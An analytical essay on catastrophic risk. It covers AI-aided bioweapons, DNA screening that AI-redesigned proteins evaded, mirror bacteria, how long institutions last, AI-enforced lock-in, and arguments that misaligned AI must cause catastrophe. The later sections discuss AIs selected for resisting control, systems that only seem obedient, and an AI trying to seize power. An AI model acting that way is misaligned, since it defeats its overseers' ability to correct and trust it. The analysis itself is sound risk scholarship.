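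Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for sequences that resemble known dangers. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign hazardous proteins so that screening software often missed them. The team worked with screening providers on a patch, and the patched software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The team tested the designs only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been dangerous. Many companies screen voluntarily, but Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, still counts DNA screening among the gaps in American rules.

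The best evidence that a new vaccine platform can work quickly is the 2020 Pfizer–BioNTech trial, which randomized about 43,500 people and found 95 percent protection against symptomatic COVID-19. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a plan to have vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a threat. But in August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 vaccine projects, worth almost $500 million, that used mRNA, one of the fastest methods.

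Even 100 days could be too slow without other measures. An outbreak that started with one person and doubled every three days would, if nothing slowed it, reach the whole world in about 100 days. If respirators and clean air stretched the doubling time to 12 days, one case would become only about 320 over the same period. General defences therefore also gain time for tailored ones.

ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. If each layer stopped only half of attempts, independently of the others, one attempt in 512 would get through. But according to the analysis, restricting information and materials may block a lone attacker, while governments must rely mostly on deterrence against a state programme. If six of the nine layers did nothing against a state, one attempt in eight would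 get through.

### When both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show that the balance between attack and defence can change when both sides spend more on what they already do, although people often speak of it as a fixed property of a technology. For example, a wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker goes around it. If both countries double their spending and the wall now covers the whole border, the defender gains far more than the attacker.

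One of their models concerns software with N hidden flaws. An attacker who finds A of them can use only those that the defender, who finds D, has missed. If the two search independently, the expected number of usable flaws is

A × (N − D)/N.

The table shows the results for ten flaws when both sides find the same number of them. The last column is a further calculation from the same model.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected flaws only the attacker knows | Chance the attacker has at least one |
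|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

More effort helps the attacker at first, then the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, and list four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

- Full protection at any one point defeats an attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully protect every point.
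- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find weakly protected points.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and does real damage if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition, because interceptors interfere with one another. If each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of stopping its target, ten interceptors facing ten missiles let one through on average, and a thousand facing a thousand let through a hundred.

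Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their conditions suggest that whether defence can keep up depends on what the defender tries to cover. Nobody can prepare a separate vaccine for each of trillions of variants, so a defender who relies on tailored remedies may never reach the point where more investment helps. A pathogen has far fewer ways to enter the human body, and covering those is at least conceivable.

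The last column of the table shows, though, that if one unprotected point is enough for a catastrophe, the defender gains almost nothing until coverage is complete. Stopping an ordinary epidemic doesn't require complete coverage, because a pathogen that gets past the defences in one place still dies out if it can't spread well enough from there. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search. If they appear faster than defenders can find them, extra investment may never give defenders the advantage.

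### Mirror bacteria

The hardest known case for defence is a mirror bacterium, which nobody has made. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, and life consistently uses right-handed DNA and left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. It could not evolve from existing life, but Glickstein (2026) says in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to make one in 10 to 30 years.

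In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) argue that immune systems recognize invaders largely by the shape of their molecules and might barely respond to reversed ones. The viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, and many microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. The paper does not rule out lethal infections in a large fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Most of the group were sceptical of the danger at first, and Adamala had herself worked toward making mirror cells.

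Doctors would have some treatments for mirror bacteria. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, expect a few existing antibiotics to still work, and suggest that chemists could make mirror versions of others. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* gives less encouraging results for the drugs it covers. Antibiotics also usually depend on the immune system to help clear an infection, and Cooper and Sweere compare the likely patients to people born with either of two severe immune disorders, which kill 40 percent or more of those who have them despite aggressive treatment.

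The bigger difficulty is controlling mirror bacteria outdoors. Air filters and ultraviolet light would still work against them, because neither depends on the handedness of molecules, but nobody can filter the air over a wheat field. Breeders might engineer a few resistant crops, but not whole ecosystems. People couldn't count on a released predator to eliminate the bacteria either, because in a well-mixed population, a predator that eats only one kind of prey starves before it has eaten the last of it. Cooper and Sweere compare removing established mirror bacteria to removing ink from water, and Adamala and colleagues conclude that no countermeasure could be deployed widely enough.

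If so, the vulnerability window would open when someone became able to make mirror bacteria and would never close. Blocking two thirds of transmission between people would not help much if the soil kept reinfecting them. The only dependable defence would be to prevent anyone from gaining that ability, or to keep the chance that anyone uses it extremely low. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* therefore focuses on prevention, and Adamala and colleagues want no one to fund or permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria.

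The chemist Ting Zhu, whose laboratory makes mirror molecules, thinks a moratorium on basic research would be premature. Zhu (2025) reports that his group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, and had been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror ribosome, the structure that makes proteins in a cell. Nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Zhu proposes treating the first such cell as a checkpoint, after which governments would still have time to regulate. He also notes that the sugar chains on a bacterium's surface vary more in handedness than proteins do, so the immune system might respond to mirror bacteria better than the warning suggests.

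One expert interviewed by Cara (2026), in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*, doesn't take the threat seriously at all because no one has come close to making mirror life. That is a reason to expect mirror life to take a long time, but it doesn't answer a claim about what would happen once it existed. Zhu's point about immunity does bear on that claim. If mirror bacteria turned out to be feeble outside the laboratory, they would be feeble every time, so uncertainty about this doesn't add up over the years as a yearly risk would. Researchers can also reduce this uncertainty without making a mirror organism. In Ireland (2026), *Danger in the mirror*, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady says a laboratory could test whether the immune system detects mirror molecules, and calls this the next big thing to check.

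Researchers have so far refrained from making mirror bacteria. Ireland reports that the scientists behind the warning believe nobody is now trying to make them, that several American funders have ruled out supporting such work, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. There is no binding worldwide ban. Researchers lose little at present by giving up mirror bacteria, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them. In that respect, the case is closer to human cloning than to the atomic bomb.

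### What AI changes

AI could increase the number of capable actors, and it could shorten the time that defenders need. If it made ten times as many people capable and also closed each window of vulnerability ten times as fast, the risk per window would stay the same. But the two effects may not arrive together. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days in 2020, so an AI system that designed vaccines instantly would have saved at most two days unless it also sped up trials and manufacturing.

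Attackers face practical obstacles as well. In the summer of 2025 the research organization Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks relevant to virus research, some with AI models and some with only the internet. About 5 percent of those with AI models and 7 percent of those with only the internet completed the core tasks. Only nine people completed them, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect in either direction.

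Many people attribute the result to tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from working at a bench. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found from the transcripts that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This makes the result less reassuring, because better models can remove one of the obstacles, though the transcripts don't show how many more novices would have succeeded with better advice.

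Government test results are mixed too. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found models getting better at answering biology questions but still struggling to complete a design task from start to finish. In the same month, October 2026, the head of the security service MI5 warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) examines how far such evaluations are from measuring real-world risk. A model's test score doesn't measure how many people want to cause harm or how many of them have a laboratory.

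In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used its Claude model for research that could have supported biological weapons. Gounder stresses that the company blocked this work even though no law required it to. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate from, and research that could support a weapon could often also support a vaccine.

### What forecasters expect

In a 2022 tournament, about 170 people, half of them specialists and half "superforecasters" with strong records on short-term questions, debated and estimated long-term risks. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, gives their median chances of a pathogen killing more than 1 percent of humanity within five years:

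| Pathogen | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | Superforecasters | 0.25% | 1.5% | 4% |
| Engineered | Specialists | 1.22% | 8% | 10.25% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.69% | 3.62% |
| Not engineered | Specialists | 1% | 5% | 8.14% |

The specialists' answers imply a risk from engineered pathogens of about 0.36 percent a year between 2030 and 2050, falling to about 0.05 percent a year for the rest of the century, which fits the idea of a time of perils. Their implied risk from other pathogens also falls, from about 0.2 to 0.07 percent a year, which might mean that they expect general defences to improve. The superforecasters' implied risk from engineered pathogens barely changes, from 0.06 to 0.05 percent a year. All these rates are rough, because they come from medians of separate answers and people may not have checked what their answers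 implied for each year.

Clancy uses the forecasts to ask whether speeding up science does more good than harm. In his model, science makes people healthier and richer, but at some point it also makes engineered pandemics possible, and the yearly risk jumps. If civilization is safe, faster science is worthwhile as long as the new dangers raise yearly mortality by less than about 0.15 percentage points, and the forecasts are well below that. The possibility of extinction makes the answer much less clear. The specialists' forecast of yearly extinction risk is about 140 times the superforecasters'. With the specialists' figures, faster science does more harm than good in one version of the model if the future is worth more than 100 years of present welfare.

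Clancy also describes a case in which faster science lengthens a vulnerability window. Ordinary research might produce the weapon while AI, developing separately, produces the defence. Suppose the defence will arrive in 2050 however fast ordinary research moves. If faster research brings the weapon forward from 2040 to 2035, the window grows from ten years to fifteen, and its risk rises by half.

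In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI models matched a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. With mandatory DNA screening and strong safeguards on those models, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent. Over ten years, the chance of such an epidemic would be 14 percent without these measures and 4 percent with them.

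## Do protective institutions have to last for ever?

History supports the claim that no single protective institution lasts, but people can stay protected as long as another one takes over the work in time. Premise 7 of the inevitability argument leaves out this possibility. It states that treaties lapse, governments fall and agencies lose their budgets, so every ban or safeguard eventually ends and the danger it was holding back returns.

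An office can last far longer than any of its holders, as the Chinese throne did. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood reports that the reigns of emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 ended at a constant rate, with a half-life of ten years. Yet China still had an emperor more than 2,100 years after the first. Some of the handovers went badly, and at times rival emperors ruled different parts of the country. Anyone who relies on succession therefore has to ask how often it fails and how dangerous the gaps are.

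### What a gap costs

Suppose the safeguards against some catastrophe fail once a century and take a year to restore. The risk is 1 percent a year while they are down and zero otherwise. The average risk is about 0.01 percent a year, and the median wait for the catastrophe is about 7,000 years, compared with 69 years without safeguards. Even safeguards that keep failing for as long as civilization exists can make the wait a hundred times longer.

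Catastrophe is still certain in the limit, because the gaps keep recurring and each is as dangerous as the last. For lasting survival, either the gaps or the risk within them must keep shrinking fast enough. If each repair took half as long as the one before, the gaps over all time would total two years, and the total risk would be about 2 percent.

Repairing safeguards quickly is as useful as preventing failures. If the safeguards took ten years to restore, the median wait would drop to about 690 years, the same as if they took one year to restore but failed every decade.

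This example assumes that gaps come at random. Real safeguards are more likely to fail during a war or a political collapse, when the danger may also be greatest. If the risk during the gap year were 20 percent instead of 1 percent, the median wait would be only about 310 years.

A second safeguard helps a great deal if it fails independently of the first. If each is down 1 percent of the time, both are down together only 0.01 percent of the time, and the median wait rises to about 690,000 years. But if a great war also disables both for a year every five centuries, the median wait falls to about 33,000 years. As with Eubanks's hard drives, the shared cause of failure soon matters more than the separate ones.

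Backups also help only where one working safeguard is enough. If any one country could make enough vaccine for everyone, closed laboratories elsewhere would matter little. But every country has to enforce a ban on a weapon that could end civilization from anywhere. If 200 countries each enforced the ban 99 percent of the time, independently of one another, it would be in force everywhere only 13 percent of the time.

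### How long do states and constitutions last?

Several researchers have studied how long empires and states last, using the methods doctors apply to patients' survival. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) retested Samuel Arbesman's 2011 finding that an empire's chance of ending doesn't depend on its age. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* (Harper) found the same for farming civilizations. But *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer and colleagues, 2023) found that young states were safer than old ones. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007), the main source on constitutions, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton tried to identify every national constitution since 1789.

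| Study | What it covers | Typical lifetime | Failure rate with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbesman | 41 empires, 3000 BCE to 600 CE | Mean of about 220 years | Constant |
| Ciliberti | 168 empires over five millennia | Mean of 298 years, median of 210 | Constant |
| Harper | 87 farming civilizations | Median of about 200 years | Constant, 0.35% a year |
| Scheffer and colleagues | 324 states before 1800 | Mean of about 200 years | Rises for two centuries, then levels off |
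| Elkins and colleagues | 792 constitutions since 1789 | Mean of 17 years | Falls in the long run |

Harper gives a half-life of 82 years, but a rate of 0.35 percent a year implies the figure of about 200 in the table.

The evidence for a constant rate is decent but not conclusive. If the rate is constant, the standard deviation of lifetimes should equal the mean, and Ciliberti finds a standard deviation of 310 years and a mean of 298. A statistical test detected no departure from a constant rate, but Ciliberti estimated the mean from the same data, which makes the test easier to pass.

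Scheffer's team had a larger sample than Arbesman's and, according to Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024), found the same pattern in a separate database of 291 societies. But a state's risk of ending stops rising after about two centuries, whereas a person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

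None of these studies of states suggests that they grow safer with age. This is a little surprising, because selection alone should make the failure rate fall as the weaker states disappear. If some states were sturdier than others from the start, a constant rate for the whole group suggests that many individual states were becoming more fragile. States may also collapse with little warning. In Ciliberti's data, empires that lasted less than three centuries typically did not shrink before they collapsed.

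A constitution's risk of ending, by contrast, peaks at about age 15 and then falls by roughly a quarter by age 50, according to I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009), which presents later results from the same team. Perhaps people grow attached to a constitution that has lasted, but the risk could also fall because fragile constitutions end early and leave the sturdier ones.

Replacing a safeguard quickly can make up for its short life. A safeguard that lasted 17 years, like the average constitution, but took only a month to replace would give a median wait of about 14,000 years at the same 1 percent risk during gaps. One that lasted 300 years, like an empire, but took ten years to replace would give a median wait of only about 2,100 years.

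### When an institution ends but its work goes on

Some states in these data ended without collapsing. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, describes the database that Scheffer's team used. Its end dates include Rome's change from republic to empire and coups that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. After such changes, many officials may have gone on collecting taxes and repairing canals much as before, so the database counts too many failures for premise 7. Kemp hopes that later versions will separate real collapses from changes of ruling elite.

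Elkins and colleagues tried to measure how much of a constitution survives when a country replaces it. Across 92 features, new constitutions have a correlation of 0.53 with the ones they replace, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. When countries amend a constitution instead, the correlation between the old and new versions is 0.98.

A constitution can also change while the system of government stays the same, or stay the same while the system changes. The Dominican Republic had 29 constitutions after 1844, the most of any country, and stayed authoritarian under nearly all of them. Colombia went through several changes of regime under a single constitution. The same could happen to a safeguard if, for example, an inspection agency kept its name, offices and staff for a century after it had stopped inspecting anything.

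Constitutions last longer when people can change them easily. Elkins and colleagues estimate that an easily amended constitution has a 70 percent chance of reaching age 50, compared with 13 percent for one that is hard to amend. They reason that a leader who can't work within the rules or change them legally is more likely to throw them out. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached age 100. It also reports that two of the same researchers credited the Norwegian constitution's long life to its flexibility.

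Making a safeguard easy to amend is risky, because people can use amendments to remove the protection as well as update it. A ban on biological weapons that let each government add exceptions might last for centuries but prevent very little.

### What weapons treaties add

These data are only a rough guide to treaties, which can outlive the states that sign them. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over its treaty obligations. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) explains that Scheffer's team left out modern states partly because they work so differently from earlier ones. But Scheffer told the University of Exeter that modern societies can't expect to be immune to what brought down earlier societies.

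The theory that Elkins and colleagues use to explain why constitutions survive applies to treaties too. A citizen who resists an overreaching ruler alone will probably lose, so everyone may prefer to give in. A clear written rule helps citizens agree on what counts as a violation and expect others to resist it with them. Similarly, governments are more likely to act together against a cheat if the treaty clearly defines cheating, provided they find out that it happened.

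The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to draft it and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

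That gap lasted about 17 years, and most of the world didn't know about it. Repairs can't begin until somebody notices the failure, so a safeguard that fails secretly may stay broken far longer than one that fails publicly. Negotiations to add inspections failed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. But the treaty has done some good. No government now openly claims a right to biological weapons, and the wording covers new agents without amendment because it bans them by purpose instead of listing them.

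**Nuclear weapons.** The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, has inspectors, but they missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. After the programme came to light following the Gulf War of 1991, governments agreed on stronger inspection powers. The treaty was also due to expire after 25 years unless its members renewed it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. In both cases, people repaired or renewed the safeguard in time.

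Other failures have lasted. India and Pakistan never joined the treaty and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. None of the three has given up its weapons. The gap-and-repair model is too optimistic for failures like these, since each one can add permanently to the risk. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963 might have them by the 1970s. Bostrom gives treaties part of the credit.

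The nuclear taboo has no office that could close and no expiry date, but one use of the weapons might end it.

A protective institution doesn't have to last for ever if it removes the danger altogether, as the World Health Organization's campaign against smallpox shows is sometimes possible. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977, and the organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign could then shut down without the disease coming back.

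Some risk of smallpox remains. A fatal infection in 1978 came from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and the United States and Russia still keep samples of the virus. Routine vaccination has stopped, so most people now have no immunity. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported making horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by mail. If people can make smallpox this way, preventing its return will again depend on institutions that have to keep working.

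### Policing the world

Bostrom's two remedies for a vulnerable world, preventive policing and global governance, would go much further than any of these treaties. He thinks some dangers would need only policing, some only governance, and some both.

Bostrom thinks a general defence against dangers like an easily made weapon of mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of everyone in the world. In some scenarios the system would have to exist before anyone invented the weapon. He also describes narrower measures that could reduce particular risks. To make biological attacks harder, for example, governments could check the backgrounds of people in some laboratories and license amateur biologists. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine.

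These measures may not have to last for ever, because an affordable defence could close the vulnerability window. If a defence were 50 years away, a world authority that failed at the same rate as Ciliberti's empires would have about an 85 percent chance of lasting until then, while one as fragile as a typical constitution would have a 19 percent chance. If no defence is possible, the authority or its successors would have to keep working indefinitely.

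Strict controls might also delay the defence. Suppose a danger carries a risk of 1 percent a year and researchers working freely would find a defence in 20 years. The chance of catastrophe before then is 18 percent. If controls halve the yearly risk but slow research so that the defence takes 50 years, the chance rises to 22 percent. This is a reason to prefer narrow controls that leave most defensive research unrestricted.

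A government with the power to prevent a catastrophe may also use that power for other purposes. Officials who could watch everyone could track down a terrorist, but they could also track down their critics. Most economists have long thought farm subsidies wasteful, but governments still pay them because a small group benefits and organizes to keep them. A world government could be just as responsive to narrow interests, and nobody could move to another country to escape it.

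A regime that became both terrible and permanent could be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Suppose surveillance cuts the risk of extinction from 0.2 to 0.05 percent a year but adds a 0.2 percent yearly chance of permanent tyranny. The total risk of existential catastrophe then rises from 0.2 to 0.25 percent a year. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones, but anyone arguing for surveillance has to count both risks.

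Bostrom says little about the downsides of stronger government, arguing that people already know them well. Hanson objects on Overcoming Bias that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government should look just as hard for unfamiliar harms. He also cites the legal warning that "bad cases make bad law". It may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely disasters that call for less. Hanson adds that existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, citing the policy response to nanotechnology as an example.

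This is a good objection to building a worldwide surveillance system in response to one frightening story. It is less persuasive against measures that would be cheap and useful in ordinary circumstances, such as checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences. Hanson himself suggests improving how governments work in general, so that people can get more of the benefits with less of the harm.

### Could AI make institutions permanent?

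The historical record comes from institutions that depended on people, who die, change their minds and can't fully control their successors. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove those limits. It draws on *AGI and Lock-in* by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is, roughly, AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

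Suppose a dominant government wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely. It could train an AGI to understand and want to enforce the constitution, then put it in charge of the police and the army, or it could build every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It could store copies of the AGI in many places, so no single disaster would destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same aims. Forethought compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

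Two rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty. Each would have to verify that all of the other's military and police systems would obey the treaty. That would require people to understand the inner workings of AI systems far better than they do now, and Forethought claims only that such verification should be possible in principle.

Forethought lists other reasons change might slow down. Rulers might live indefinitely or design successors who share their values. If people discovered nearly every useful technology, fewer inventions would upset the existing order. If defence became much easier than attack, countries might stop conquering one another.

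A government wouldn't need all of this at the start. It might secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the government would last for ever depends on how its chance of failure changes from one period to the next.

If that chance is 5 percent in every period, the government is certain to fall eventually, even though each period is twice as long as the one before. The median wait is roughly 100,000 years, because the yearly risk falls about as slowly as in the 0.01/*n* example. If the chance instead halves each period, from 5 percent to 2.5 percent and so on, the government has about a 90 percent chance of lasting for ever.

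Most of Forethought's argument doesn't require literal permanence. Forethought follows Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman in defining lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. A locked-in society could keep changing within a much smaller range of possible futures.

Critics can point out that almost nothing in history has stayed fixed for so long. Forethought replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The comparison shows that change can stop, but we already know that a roulette wheel slows down. For society, evidence that change will stop has to come from the proposed mechanisms, which nobody has tested.

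Copying an AGI would protect it against fires and local attacks, but not against a flaw that every copy shared, such as a misunderstanding of what the constitution meant. Checking later versions against the original would preserve that flaw. The scheme also depends on giving an AI system the intended aims, which is an unsolved problem.

Rigid human constitutions tend not to last long, which is a bad sign for a plan to fix one in place. But they often fail because a leader finds it easier to replace them than to obey them, and a leader couldn't do that if the army enforced the constitution. Forethought also allows the locked-in values to include rules for how those values should change.

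Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists lock-in, the idea that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, among the weakest parts of his case. He calls his own main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

### Permanent tyranny and temporary protection

The general claim that no protective order can last conflicts with the claim that a tyranny could last for ever. A tyranny that lasted for ever would have to avoid every terminal catastrophe, so it would be a lasting protective order, however badly it treated people. Anyone who thinks such a tyranny has a real chance of arising has to accept that terminal catastrophe is not inevitable.

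One way to resolve the conflict is to argue that tyrannies have an advantage over other protective orders. A tyrant can kill rivals and ban criticism, while voters in a free country can decide to abolish their safeguards. But tyrants also face violent succession struggles and have subordinates who are afraid to report bad news. The figures for empires and states pool harsh governments with milder ones, so they don't show which lasted longer. Anyone who makes this argument needs separate evidence that a tyrant's chance of losing power would fall fast enough.

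The claims might also be about different periods. Perhaps no order could last while people had to run it, but AI will make lasting orders possible. In that case premise 7 describes the past and may fail in the future. A treaty against making mirror bacteria could then last as long as a dictatorship, provided that the countries enforcing it stayed in power. The treaty could also be far narrower than a dictatorship, with AI systems that enforced one prohibition and left everything else to ordinary politics. But whoever controlled those systems might use them for other purposes.

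A third possibility is that neither kind of order could last for ever, but both could last a very long time. A dictatorship that survived for 10,000 years would still be terrible, and a treaty that prevented catastrophe for that long would protect hundreds of generations.

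## Must a misaligned AI eventually cause a catastrophe?

People who expect misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe reason in at least four ways, and they often run the arguments together:

- The spread argument is that dangerous AI keeps getting cheaper and easier to obtain, so somebody will eventually build or release a system that causes a catastrophe.
- The security argument is that safety requires a system that never fails, and every system fails in time.
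- The selection argument is that competition favours AI systems that gain power and escape human aims.
- The first-try argument is that present methods would probably fail on the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, and that nobody would survive to try again.

The spread, security and selection arguments depend on how yearly risks add up over long periods. Showing that the hazard rate will fall doesn't answer the first-try argument, because that argument concerns a single event.

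### "Just wait longer"

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) proposes a "Fundamental Theorem of Security", that every security system eventually fails. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer."

The paper offers examples instead of a proof. People have picked locks, escaped from maximum-security prisons and hacked computers, and the paper claims that every safety measure in history has eventually failed. But the list leaves out locks that nobody had picked by the time the building came down. A safeguard can go out of use before it fails, just as the coat in Aristotle's example could have been cut up but wore out first.

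They also generalize from AI failures that an AI designed to do something will eventually fail to do it. For instance, they predict that joke-writing software will sometimes be unfunny. That prediction is safe for a task software performs millions of times, but it gives no estimate of how often a failure would be fatal.

Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine in a podcast interview that *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into numbered premises. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a century or more. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he argues that a single bug would void any guarantee of safety, even if a short circuit introduced the bug after the design was finished.

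These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can guarantee safety, but the lack of a guarantee doesn't make failure certain. A system with a one in 10,000 chance of failing fatally each year isn't guaranteed to be safe, but it has a 99 percent chance of lasting a century. Failure is eventually certain only if the yearly chance also stays high enough. Yampolskiy gives a reason to expect that it will. AI systems keep improving and may start to modify themselves, and people will keep trying to misuse them, so the system that has to be safe changes every year.

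### Would competition select for dangerous systems?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the selection argument in a 2023 paper, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection happens wherever things vary, pass on their traits, and spread at different rates because of those traits. AI systems meet these conditions because developers make many versions, base new ones on old ones, and keep those that do well. Hendrycks expects companies and armies that hand decisions to AI to outcompete those that hold back. The systems that spread would then be good at gaining influence and hard to switch off, even if nobody wanted that.

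AI systems that resist human control can become common if they keep even a small advantage in spreading. If they start as 1 percent of all systems and spread 10 percent faster than the others in each generation, they make up about half of all systems after 48 generations. But if customers abandon disobedient systems, so that these spread 10 percent more slowly than the others, their share falls below 0.01 percent in the same time.

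The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think the second case is more realistic, because people decide which systems to copy. They compare AI development to the domestication of animals, in which breeders can select for docility. But they accept that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could become very dangerous. The dispute continues. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes an exchange in the journal PNAS with three researchers who had warned about "evolvable AI".

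Domestication is a fair description of how companies develop AI today. But breeders can select only for traits they notice, and a developer who rewards systems for seeming obedient may get some that only seem obedient. Hendrycks's argument is best read as a reason the hazard rate might rise. Its strength depends on how well buyers and developers can tell what they are choosing.

### Only one try

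Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the first-try argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think people would lose control of superhuman AI by default. They limit the claim to superintelligence built with roughly today's techniques and understanding.

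Suppose the first misaligned AI has a 90 percent chance of destroying civilization, and that if civilization survives it, no later system poses any danger. The hazard is then 0.9 once and zero afterward, so the hazards have a finite sum and the chance of lasting survival is 10 percent. Everything critics say about falling hazard rates is true in this case, but civilization is still in grave danger. To answer the argument, critics have to dispute the 90 percent.

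To show that catastrophe is inevitable, the argument also needs the premise that somebody will build the machine, because people could decline to. Lawfare's account of the book includes the point that physics permits superintelligence, as it permitted aeroplanes and nuclear weapons. That makes superintelligence possible, but whether anyone builds it also depends on money, difficulty and law.

Yudkowsky explains why it is so hard to succeed on the first try in the essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. In 1982, engineers sent new battery software to the Viking 1 lander on Mars. It accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they permanently lost contact and could not send a correction. A decade later, Mars Observer went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely cause was fuel vapour that had leaked past a valve and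 built up over eleven months in zero gravity, conditions that no test on Earth had fully reproduced.

He argues that tests on weaker AI have the same defect. Any experiment that people can survive uses a system that can't kill everyone, and a capable system may know that. He compares this to judging whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars.

The examples are less one-sided than he makes them seem. Viking 1 was NASA's first landing on Mars, and it had worked there for six years before the faulty update. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, Joe Carlsmith points out that people sometimes get complex things right the first time, such as the moon landing. They do it by practising where the stakes are lower. Apollo 10, for example, rehearsed almost everything except the landing. Carlsmith adds that people can still learn from AI failures that don't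 end the world, such as when a system is caught trying to seize power.

How much those lessons help depends on how well they carry over. Suppose that a superintelligence would have 20 separate fatal flaws without prior testing, and that work on weaker systems removes each with the same probability. If that probability is 90 percent, the chance of removing all 20 is only 12 percent. At 99 percent it is 82 percent, and at 99.9 percent it is 98 percent. Yudkowsky's examples are good evidence against relying on the 90 percent figure, but they can't establish which figure is right for AI. A commenter on his essay made much the same complaint.

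### Can defenders keep a lead?

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 solidly supports one point in the spread argument, that AI capabilities become cheap very quickly. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by about three months on average. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and still only some months behind. Epoch AI also found in March 2025 that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

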